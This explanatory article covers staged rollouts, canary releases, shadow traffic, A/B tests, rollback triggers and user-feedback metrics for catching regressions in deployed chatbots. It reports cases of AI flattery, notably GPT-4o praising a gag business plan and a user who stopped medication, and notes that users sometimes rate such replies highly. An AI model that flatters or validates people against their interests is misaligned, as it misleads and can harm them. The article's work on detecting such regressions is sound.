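# Staged rollouts, canary releases and online metrics for catching regressions in AI models

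## What is a staged rollout, and what counts as a regression in a model?

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version of its software to a small share of users first, and to everyone else only if that goes well. Large web companies have long worked this way, and companies that run AI chatbots now do the same. The company compares users on the new version with those still on the old one, then either widens the release or returns users to an earlier version, which is called a rollback.

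Engineers who run large services took the term "canary" from the caged birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release engineering, uses the word for a partial, time-limited release of a change, which engineers watch to decide whether to continue the rollout. The part of the service that stays on the old version is the control. A canary limits the harm a faulty version can do. In the chapter's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% if it had been released to everyone.

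In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version over the same period. Each group is an arm of the test. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to the same statistical roots as the clinical trial. It also describes companies that raise the share of users in an experiment from 1% to 5% to 10%, and that abort very bad versions early. Canary releases and A/B tests overlap a good deal, and Google's engineers regard canarying as effectively a kind of A/B test. The main difference is that engineers run a canary to find out whether something broke, while experimenters run an A/B test to find out which version is better.

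### The layers of a deployed chatbot

ChatGPT and Claude each consist of several layers, though users see a single product. The base layer is the weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The developer adds a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Many products also add a memory of earlier conversations, search tools and filters. Serving software runs the weights on specialized chips for many users at once. For users, a model update is a change to any of these layers that alters what they get from the model.

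In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort such changes into three groups. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, either through further training or through quantization, which stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Changes at the system layer affect the system prompt, the filters, the tools or the rules that decide which model handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the programming interface, and switches from one model to another during a session. Outsiders often cannot tell that anything has changed. Of the nine model developers Abraham and Bucknall examined, only two published a central list showing which dated version each general product name currently points to. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while moving it through several model versions.

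Changes to the settings, code or prompts around a model can do as much damage as changes to its weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code, its programming assistant, between March 4 and April 16, 2026. Each made the product worse without changing the model's weights. The company first lowered the default amount of reasoning. It then shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies.

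Changing the serving software can change a model's behavior even when the weights and the prompt stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and different programs add in different orders and at different precision. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under nine software configurations on the same 500 questions. They recorded the model's most likely first token (a word or a piece of one). Compared with a high-precision reference, three configurations in a common 16-bit format changed that token on 1.2% to 1.8% of the questions, and one with 8-bit weights changed it on 4.4%. Running prompts in batches of 50 instead of one at a time changed it on 1%.

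These averages are small, but the changes are concentrated on a few questions. In the five ordinary 16-bit configurations, every change occurred on one of 39 questions where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. One configuration changed the token on 1.8% of all questions but on 23% of the near-ties. Wu and Xu point out that a prompt is a near-tie of this kind when the model is close to the line between answering and refusing. Their measurements show that identical weights don't guarantee identical behavior, but they cover only a single token from one small model, so they don't show how often whole answers get worse.

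Outright faults in serving can have much larger effects. In August and September 2025, three overlapped at Anthropic: a routing error, a misconfigured group of servers that corrupted some output, and a flaw in a compiler, which translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists one period of degraded answers from August 5 to September 4.

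The layers also complicate rollback. A model may depend on a particular search index or method of preparing its input, so restoring only the old weights can leave the model mismatched with the rest of the system. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the whole configuration as the unit to roll back, rather than the model alone.

### Regressions with and without an error code

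In ordinary software, a regression is a feature that worked before a change and fails after it. Slower replies and higher memory use are performance regressions. A behavioral regression is a change for the worse in how a model acts, such as more flattery or less honesty. It can happen while the service stays up and replies arrive on time.

Web servers attach a numeric code to every reply, and certain codes mean failure. A program can count these codes separately for the old and new versions, detect that the new one fails far more often, and reverse the release without anyone reading the replies. Google's chapter describes this arrangement.

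After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, a Reddit user described asking the chatbot about a business plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag product. The chatbot called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the same case alongside more serious ones, including praise for a user who had stopped taking medication. This behavior is called sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. It matters to users because the chatbot agrees with them even when they are wrong or when agreeing is against their interests.

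The software that counts errors records the reply about the business plan as a success because it is complete, well formed and carries the code for a normal response. The user may also like it and give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. The error count therefore stays flat while the rating may rise, and a developer who watches both could mistake the regression for an improvement.

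More careful counting does not remove the difficulty. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple statistic for the drift between one version of a system, $t$, and the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from a test set $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces, which can be answering, abstaining, passing the request to a human, or authorizing an action. $D$ is the share of requests on which the type changes between versions. A high $D$ does not necessarily mean harm, because the new version may be right to refuse what the old one allowed. A $D$ of zero does not rule out harm either. Praise for a hopeless plan and sober criticism of it both count as answers, so a model could switch from criticism to praise on every request and $D$ would still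 be zero. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends also checking whether answers are correct.

Such a check is easy to define when a question has a right answer. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is $\Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1]$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In each of five pairs of models tested on one set of short programming problems, the older model solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the newer model failed on between 17 and 40 of those. A new version can score higher on average and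 still be worse for the people whose questions flipped.

Even when there is an answer key, whether a model has become worse depends on how it is used. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites measurements by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks that the later version put around its code. The marks broke any program that ran the output directly, but hardly affected people who copied the code by hand.

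There is no answer key for tone, candor or effort, so somebody has to decide what counts as better. Anthropic deliberately cut Claude Code's default reasoning. In the company's tests, the change slightly lowered quality on most tasks and considerably reduced waiting time. Users said they would rather wait, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. The tests had measured both quality and waiting time correctly, but the company had misjudged which one its users cared about more.

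### Why tests before release are not enough

An offline evaluation is a test that a developer runs on stored or written prompts before real users see the new version. An online signal is any measurement that comes from real use, such as ratings, return visits, complaints, or automatic checks of conversations. Offline evaluation is cheaper and puts nobody at risk, and OpenAI describes its own offline tests as a proxy for how useful a model will be. But a set of test prompts contains only what its writers thought of, so it misses some of what users do, such as making unexpected requests, continuing a conversation for hours, or returning the next day to a half-finished one.

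Two regressions in Claude Code got past Anthropic's checks before release. Anthropic tested a limit on reply length for several weeks, and the evaluations it chose showed no regression. A 3% drop appeared on one evaluation only after release, when engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The other regression, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, got past code review, automated tests and use by the company's own staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Better offline tests would have caught the first problem, and perhaps the second, but only if someone had thought of them before release.

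Developers are also poor at predicting which of their changes will help. Kohavi and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the promising ideas tested at their companies failed to improve the metric they targeted. In mature products such as search engines, the failure rate was 80% to 90%. These ideas were for web features, not language models, but the results are a reason to expect that some model updates that look good in the laboratory will disappoint in use.

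### Other releases that go by the name "staged"

Developers call several kinds of gradual release "staged", but only a release to a random share of users gives a fair comparison of versions. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, apart from chance differences, in age, patience, profession, the kinds of questions they ask, and everything else except the version they receive. Running both versions over the same days is just as important. Google's engineers warn against comparing a service before and after a change, because people use it differently on a Monday than on a weekend, and that difference can be mistaken for an effect of the release.

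An opt-in test goes to volunteers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would in some cases add an "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers can describe what feels wrong, which is more informative than a thumbs-down. But they are likely to be keener and more experienced than the average user, and they know they are trying something new, so their satisfaction is a weak guide to everyone else's.

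Early access for selected partners creates a similar bias, in this case because the developer picks the participants. A software company that receives a model a few weeks early will try it on its own work and may find faults that general tests would miss, but its engineers are unlikely to notice how the model talks to a lonely teenager.

Publishing a model's weights in stages is different from a staged rollout. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 over about nine months, starting with the smallest version, so that people could study possible misuse before the largest became available. This kind of release has no control group that keeps an older version, and the developer cannot roll it back because it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

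Random assignment lets a developer attribute a difference between the arms to the new version if the difference is larger than chance would produce, but it doesn't ensure that the developer measured the right thing. A staged rollout can therefore catch a harm only if some online signal responds to it before everyone has the new version. A server that fails one request in five is caught in time, since Kohavi and colleagues describe systems that give a first reading of critical measures within minutes. But a model that highly praises a user's hopeless business plan triggers no error code, and the user may need months to learn that the praise was wrong.

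## How does a new version move through the stages, and what stops or reverses it?

Companies order the stages of a release by how many people a fault could reach. Wu and Xu describe four stages: an offline check, shadow traffic, a canary and full promotion. Many companies also have their own staff use the new version, run an A/B test before widening the release, and keep a few users on an older version afterwards. Tests that use few resources and don't put users at risk come first, and each later stage adds another condition of real use.

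### Before users see the new version

For the offline check, Wu and Xu divide the test prompts into slices, such as long prompts or medical questions, and apply limits to each slice separately, because a version can do well on average but badly on one slice. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, checks whether a classifier keeps the same decision on inputs where it should. In 81 comparisons over three successive updates, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of these occurred in versions that performed better overall.

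When there is no answer key, developers often use a second language model as a judge, but a biased judge can let harmful updates pass. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated this with artificial scores. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10, and the acceptance rule required a gain of at least 0.05. When the judge overrated updates by 0.25, the harmful one appeared to gain 0.15 and passed. A rule that relied on the judge's scores alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten updates each. A second rule first measured the judge's bias on a separate sample, using a more trusted scoring procedure, and accepted no harmful updates. With the smallest samples, however, it also rejected about a third of the good updates.

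Shadow traffic consists of copies of real requests that the company sends to the new version. The company records the new version's answers, but users see only the old version's. Wu and Xu use this stage to test serving software under real prompt lengths and batch sizes, which a fixed set of prompts does not reproduce. Fixed prompts differ even more from real traffic for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. According to *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), the hardware an agent needs depends on the whole session: prompts that grow at every turn, helpers that the agent starts in parallel, and idle gaps while tools run.

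When Airbnb replaced its customer-support assistant, it used shadow traffic to run the same requests through the old and new systems, and compared about 1,000 turns (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*). The old system made up support actions in 2.14% of turns, and the new one did so in none. But the score for style and tone fell from 76.2 to 68.5, and repetitive wording rose from 27.7% to 32.5%. These regressions did not stop the release because none of the six launch requirements Airbnb had set in advance covered tone or repetition. The requirements included at least 90% correct answers, at most 1% bad responses, and 90% of replies within ten seconds. Zhao and colleagues treated the regressions as remaining work on the component that writes replies.

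Shadow traffic can compare a chatbot's single replies, but it cannot show where a conversation with the new version would have led, because the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer. It also cannot safely include real actions. In Google's example of a billing system, artificial test requests could charge real customers. If both versions share a cache (a store of recent results), the copied requests can also distort measurements by making the cache look more effective than it would be without them. Still, recording answers without acting on them is useful where mistakes are dangerous. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk clinical uses because it lets an organization assess accuracy without risk to patients.

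The company's own staff can supply the missing conversations by using the new version themselves. They can work on a real task for hours, notice that something feels wrong, and describe it. At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend time with each new version before launch, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". But staff can only catch problems in the version they run. InfoQ (2026) reports that during the regressions of spring 2026, Anthropic's employees were using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. The company has since said that more of them will use the exact public build.

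### Designing the canary

The canary is the first stage in which ordinary users receive the new version's answers and react to them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting each new version at 1–5% of traffic while watching the error rate, user satisfaction and how often the agent passes a conversation to a human.

A small canary protects users, but it also makes a fault hard to see in the service's overall figures. If a share $s$ of requests goes to the new version, the overall error rate is

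$$e_{\text{all}} = s\,e_{\text{new}} + (1-s)\,e_{\text{old}}$$

Google's faulty version failed on 20% of requests but received only 5% of traffic, so it raised the overall failure rate by about 1%, which engineers could mistake for a minor fault elsewhere. When they split the count by version, they see a 20% failure rate for the new version and almost none for the old one. The same dilution affects every other measurement. A sharp rise in flattery among 5% of users would barely move the average across all users, so the company has to record which version produced each answer.

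The control group has to run at the same time, so that ordinary changes in how people use the service affect both groups. A before-and-after comparison also gives everyone the new version at once, so a serious fault reaches every user before anyone can detect it.

Even with a control, engineers must compare both versions over the same period. Google describes a 30-minute canary that engineers judge by errors per hour. If an unrelated fault struck shortly before the canary began, the hourly count still includes its errors, and the new version can fail because of them.

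The next choice is whether to assign versions by request or by user. Assigning by request gives many comparisons quickly and is adequate for detecting crashes. It works badly for conversations, because the new version's first answer can change the user's next message, which may go to the old version. Google warns of this kind of contamination between consecutive requests. Memory extends the problem over days. If the new version stores a note about a user and the old version reads it a week later, the control group no longer reflects only the old version's behavior.

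For these reasons a chatbot company has to keep each user on one version across conversations. A common method is to compute a fixed number from the account's identifier and use it to assign the user to a version. Without this consistency, the company couldn't measure whether people on the new version come back more or less often. Keeping users on one version also means that a thousand users who send twenty messages each provide fewer than 20,000 independent observations. Lonkar points out that cases from one user's session tend to resemble each other, and that treating them as independent understates the uncertainty.

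Sending a smaller share of traffic to a canary limits the harm but gathers evidence more slowly, so the canary has to run longer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested small prediction models on streams of data such as flight delays and weather. Its first canary stage waits for 300 predictions by the new model that can be marked right or wrong. This takes 1,500 requests at 20% of traffic, and would take 6,000 at 5%. In the standard setting, the correct answers also arrive 800 requests late, which adds to the wait. A chatbot company faces the same kind of delay when the quality of an answer becomes clear only after the user has acted on it.

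A canary's timing and length matter as well as the number of requests it receives. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet time is likely to miss them. The canary must also last at least as long as one complete job, so a programming agent that works on a task for a day needs a canary of more than a day. The release schedule limits how long a canary can last, because a team that ships every day cannot test each version alone for a week.

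Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals and are hard to keep track of. Anthropic had a related problem with its three changes to Claude Code. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating user reports in early March 2026 but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

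Agents need limits on more than the share of traffic. Lonkar suggests restricting which tools the new version may use, how many times it may call them and which data it may reach. Splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarizes documents, but for one that changes records, Lonkar prefers shadow mode or human approval of each action. Some agents rewrite their own prompts and memories as they work. Lonkar would forbid this during a canary, because the agent would then no longer be the version that passed the offline check.

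### From the canary to everyone

A version that has caused no failures in the first canary then goes into an A/B test, usually with more people or for a longer time. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at the game platform Roblox. The team first ran the new search model on shadow traffic for a week, during which it failed no requests and answered 99% within 0.4 seconds. They then switched on one of its functions, the generation of extra search queries, for a random 10% of users, with another 10% as the control. After four days, the number of games per user that were found by search and played for more than a minimum time was 0.34% higher than in the control group. Shadow traffic could not have revealed this increase, because users did not see the new model's results during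 that stage.

Airbnb's A/B test shows how much harder it is to measure outcomes than behavior. The test confirmed a drop in replies handing the user to a human, from 5.60% to 3.08%. Zhao and colleagues also estimated that the share of users who solved their problem without human help rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the test did not settle whether users were better served.

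The company then widens the release in steps. Google recommends judging the first, small step by clear signs such as crashes and failed requests, and adding less clear-cut measures as the share grows. Larger steps also reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 will probably not appear among 10,000 users but will affect about ten in a million. Some faults arise only at scale, such as when agents' long sessions take capacity from people waiting for a chat reply.

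Sadeghian and colleagues release a new model in only two steps, first to 20% of traffic and then to all of it. During the second step, the old model keeps making predictions in the background, so the two can still be compared even though no user receives the old model's output. This takes little compute for a small prediction model. With a large language model, it would mean generating two answers to every request, so Wu and Xu instead check a sample of requests against the reference configuration after full release. That check can detect drift in the model's output, but it cannot show how the same users would have fared on the old version.

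A holdout preserves that comparison. The company keeps a small group of users on an older version for a long time, often through several releases, so that it can measure effects too slow for an A/B test of a few days. A holdout can also reveal losses that accumulate. If every release may be up to one point worse than the last on some measure, ten releases can lose ten points although each passed its own test. Lonkar states the general bound for offline comparisons. Let $Q(A)$ be the score of the current version and $Q(A_0)$ that of the original reference. Each new version may fall at most $\epsilon$ below the reference then in use, and each replacement of the reference may lose at most $\rho_k$. Then

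$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) \ge -\Big(\epsilon + \sum_k \rho_k\Big)$$

The more often the reference changes, the more total loss the rules permit. A company that compares each new chatbot with the previous month's changes the reference every month.

### What triggers a rollback

A rollback trigger is a condition, fixed beforehand, that stops or reverses a release. Wu and Xu attach one of three levels of severity to each limit. The lowest only makes an entry in a log. The middle level freezes the release or sends the affected kind of request to a safer configuration, and the highest returns traffic to the reference version. During the canary, software summarizes all the limits in one health score, which in simplified form is

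$$h = 1 - \max_c \frac{m_c}{\tau_c}$$

where $m_c$ is the recent value of measure $c$ and $\tau_c$ is its limit. If the worst measure stands at 80% of its limit, $h$ is 0.2, and if any measure exceeds its limit, $h$ is negative. Because the formula takes the worst measure and not an average, fast replies cannot make up for a jump in wrong refusals.

Sadeghian and colleagues reverse a release if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if the incoming data are corrupt, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. They include the last condition because a new model can beat the old one while both are bad. Google advises absolute limits for a similar reason, since a faulty canary can degrade the control through systems they share.

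Avoiding these three conditions is not enough for promotion. Sadeghian and colleagues count only the cases on which exactly one of the two models is right, since the others say nothing about which is better. If the new model wins $n_{\text{new}}$ of those cases and the old one $n_{\text{old}}$, promotion requires

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}} \ge 1$$

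With 100 such cases, a score of 55 to 45 gives exactly 1, which is just enough. At 54 to 46, the old model stays. This is a low statistical bar because a new model that was no better would clear it about 16% of the time.

Setting the thresholds is a choice between two errors. If they are too strict, good versions fail, and Google warns that operators may start to ignore a noisy canary or turn it off. If they are too loose, bad versions get through. The balance depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the new version is worse, $H$ the cost of leaving a worse version in place, and $F$ the cost of withdrawing a good one. Rolling back is the cheaper choice when $pH > (1-p)F$, that is, when

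$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should roll back once the probability of harm passes 10%. Waiting until harm is more likely than not makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

A canary's false alarms can do more harm than the canary prevents. Sadeghian and colleagues tested their full procedure with and without its canary on 13 data streams. When retraining a model was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it any possibility of rollback, improved the result on 11 of them. The canary had rejected many new models that would have helped. But the data in these streams was changing and the old model was often going stale, so going back to it did real harm. A chatbot's previous version is usually about as good as it was last week, so an unnecessary rollback does less harm. The experiments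 also counted every error equally, whereas a chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking medication can do far more harm than one wrong forecast of a flight delay. The result is therefore only weak support for releasing chatbots without a canary, though it is a good reason to take the harm from false alarms into account.

A company can raise an alert as an intermediate step between continuing a rollout and reversing it. Sadeghian and colleagues' procedure raises an alert when there are signs of trouble but too little evidence to act on, then makes monitoring stricter for a while. Alerts are worthwhile only if someone eventually acts on them. Of the six policies they compared, the one that could only raise alerts had the worst average rank, below even doing nothing.

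For plain technical faults, software can make the decision without people. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It needs at least five minutes of data, and a single failed check normally fails the whole release. The system returns only a pass or a fail, with no measure of confidence, so that the separate rollout tool can act on the result directly. Because it learns what is normal for each service from earlier releases, it eventually accepts bad behavior as normal if engineers keep retrying a dangerous change. A chatbot company that retrains its automatic checks on recent conversations could have the same problem.

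When the evidence is a pattern of odd replies rather than a count of errors, people have to decide whether to stop the rollout. Lonkar argues that every canary needs an explicit stopping condition and an explicit authority to stop it. Without that authority, an engineer who notices a problem may have to persuade the people who want the launch before the rollout stops. Writing the condition down in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. However, if staff or software check a threshold repeatedly, chance alone will eventually push some good version over it, a problem that sequential tests address.

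### What a rollback needs, and how a prompt fix differs

A company can return to an old version only if it has kept that version in working order. For a chatbot, it must keep the whole configuration, not just the weights, and have enough chips to run it for everyone. Google describes blue/green deployment, in which engineers keep two complete copies of a service and reverse a release by redirecting traffic. This takes twice the resources, which is expensive for a large language model. If the company has already given the old version's chips to the new one, it must move them back gradually while the service stays up. OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours.

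For an agent, Lonkar lists more to keep, including the versions of its tools, the format of its memory and the steps for converting stored data back. Lonkar also recommends rehearsing the procedure. Wu and Xu add that engineers should record exactly which weights, serving software and limits were in force at each promotion, so that they can later trace a regression to the part that changed.

Sheng and Lu tested a partial rollback, in which the old model handled only the 10% of requests on which the new one seemed most likely to fail. For one update of Google's Gemma model, this raised the score on a set of programming problems by 1.8 points. It gave no clear gain in the other two updates they report, because the old model also fails on some questions that the new one would have answered correctly. The best way to pick the risky requests also differed between updates, and Sheng and Lu chose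 it after seeing the results.

Changing the system prompt is much faster than restoring old weights because it takes only a few lines of text and no extra chips. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt first, on the Sunday night before it began the rollback. But a new prompt leaves in place whatever tendency in the weights caused the trouble, and nobody has used that prompt with those weights before, whereas a rollback returns users to a configuration that has already served millions of people.

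Instructions that sound sensible can make a model perform worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested small models on tasks that included answering from supplied documents with proper citations. Adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut one model's passes on that task from 26 out of 30 to 9. These are small tests of small models, but Anthropic had a similar problem at full scale with the line that capped the length of Claude Code's replies, which it added on April 16, 2026 and removed on April 20. An emergency prompt is itself a model update, so although it can skip the slow stages, it should at least go through the offline checks. The company should replace it once the rollback is complete.

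### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback can respond only to a version that is already running, so some users will have had the bad version before it begins. For that reason, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robot software that compares automatic rollback with a test before release, concludes that developers should use both, with the test first. The test rejects a new skill that scores more than 10% below the current one. The rollback rule takes effect when performance in use has fallen more than 15% below its recent level.

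A chatbot's memory can preserve the effects of a version after it is withdrawn. If a flattering version has stored a note that a user's business plan is outstanding, the restored version will read that note in later conversations. Old conversations pose the same problem, because a model that continues one reads the earlier replies as input. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Lonkar suggests restoring a copy of the memory saved before the release, but this would also erase everything true and useful the user has told the chatbot since.

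An agent's actions are even harder to reverse. Restoring its old configuration does not unsend an email or recover a file the agent deleted without a backup. For some actions, the company can prepare a compensating step, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. Lonkar advises companies to identify actions that have no such remedy before the new version goes live, and to place stricter controls on them.

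Rolling back a model does not undo what users have already done on its advice. If someone resigned from a job or stopped a treatment because of a chatbot's approval, replacing that version a week later does not help them. They may not learn that the advice came from a version the company has since judged faulty unless the company tells them, which it can do only if it recorded who had which version.

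People also grow attached to a version, including one that the company has good reason to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested at losing a companion they liked, and within days the company gave paying subscribers access to the older model again. Withdrawing a version after a year of general use can distress many more people than ending a two-day canary that reached 1% of users, and the company has to weigh that distress against the harm of keeping the version.

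## What do ratings, return rates and automatic checks measure?

Error counts don't measure a model's behavior, so a rollback trigger for behavior has to use another metric. Some online signals come from users, who rate a reply, ask again or stop coming back. Others come from a person or program that labels conversations afterwards. The small A/B tests that OpenAI described in May 2025 relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use.

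### Ratings and side-by-side choices

ChatGPT and similar products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. In the 2023 interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) analyze in *Constraining Participation*, clicking either button opened a box for written comments. Users may leave a reply unrated, but any rating they give comes within moments of the reply.

Users usually leave replies unrated. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and these fell in 2% of conversations. Users of Meta's chatbot can give a reply a heart, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. Neither figure transfers directly to another product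 with different buttons and users.

The people who rate may also differ from those who don't. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users about their feedback habits, more than three-quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through AI forums, so their survey is weak evidence about raters in general. Such a skew matters less in an A/B test because both arms contain the same mix of people, but it becomes a problem when the new version changes who rates.

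*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem at Microsoft. After engineers moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page, clicks on it rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw it rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. The share of ratings that are positive can mislead in the same way. If annoyed users stop rating, the share goes up although nobody is happier. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the numerator and denominator of every ratio alongside the ratio.

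OpenAI considers a thumbs-down informative because it usually means something went wrong. Positive ratings are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies users would give a heart, and found that it sometimes scored valid refusals low and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Hearts also cluster at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports cases in public chat logs where users praised a model for going along with an improper request.

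It is less clear that users complain about refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before negative feedback as before other messages. Correct refusals may do worse in user feedback mainly because users don't thank the model for them.

Users can also approve of conversations with more serious faults. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe problem of this kind had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

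In a side-by-side choice, users see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. ChatGPT has also prompted users who requested a new reply to rate it as better, worse or the same. Because the same person judges both replies to the same request, these comparisons avoid much of the variation that affects separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their coverage depends on how often users are asked to compare, and the product can interrupt people only so often.

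These choices are also noisy. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators judged which of two chatbot replies was more engaging. Before training on these pairs, a program that predicts such preferences agreed with one randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it matched their verdict 67% of the time. Training raised the second figure to about 71% but barely changed the first, so anyone who compared the program only with single annotators would have missed the improvement. Ordinary users, who choose quickly and without guidelines, are unlikely to be more consistent. They also choose before acting on either reply, so they may prefer a warm, confident answer to a more accurate one.

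### Corrections, retries and long conversations

Users who never rate replies still react to them in their next message, by rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, or asking for something the reply left out. Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled 109 conversations by hand and found this kind of feedback, almost all of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages.

Nam and colleagues instead had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message. It labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as thumbs ratings. The gap between this 8% and "more than half" is probably due largely to different definitions. Liu, Zhang and Choi count a calm request to label a chart's axis as negative feedback, whereas a tone classifier would label it neutral. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model at first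 misclassified as anger, so Nam and colleagues added a step to separate pasted text from the developer's own words. On a sample of 150 messages, the final labels matched human judgment 75% of the time.

The product can also log when a user requests a new reply with a button, edits an earlier message or switches to another model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a request, partly on when users switch models. This data arrives quickly and takes users little effort to provide, but what an action means depends on the task. Someone who regenerates a factual answer probably distrusts it, while someone who regenerates a poem may just want another version to choose from.

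Conversation length can be measured for every user, but it is the most ambiguous of these signals. For Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues recorded whether the user continued within ten minutes and treated this as a sign of a satisfying reply. In Google's coding assistant, conversations with a negative tone ran to about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A long conversation there often meant that the developer was stuck. Some long conversations go smoothly but are still bad for the user. Sharma and colleagues describe people who, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its messages nearly word for word.

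### Return visits and cancellations

A company can measure return visits for almost every user with an account. OpenAI states in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they got what they came for, and that it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

Meta's A/B tests of social chatbots ran for seven days and used two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active. Engagement depth counts only people who used the product at all:

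$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

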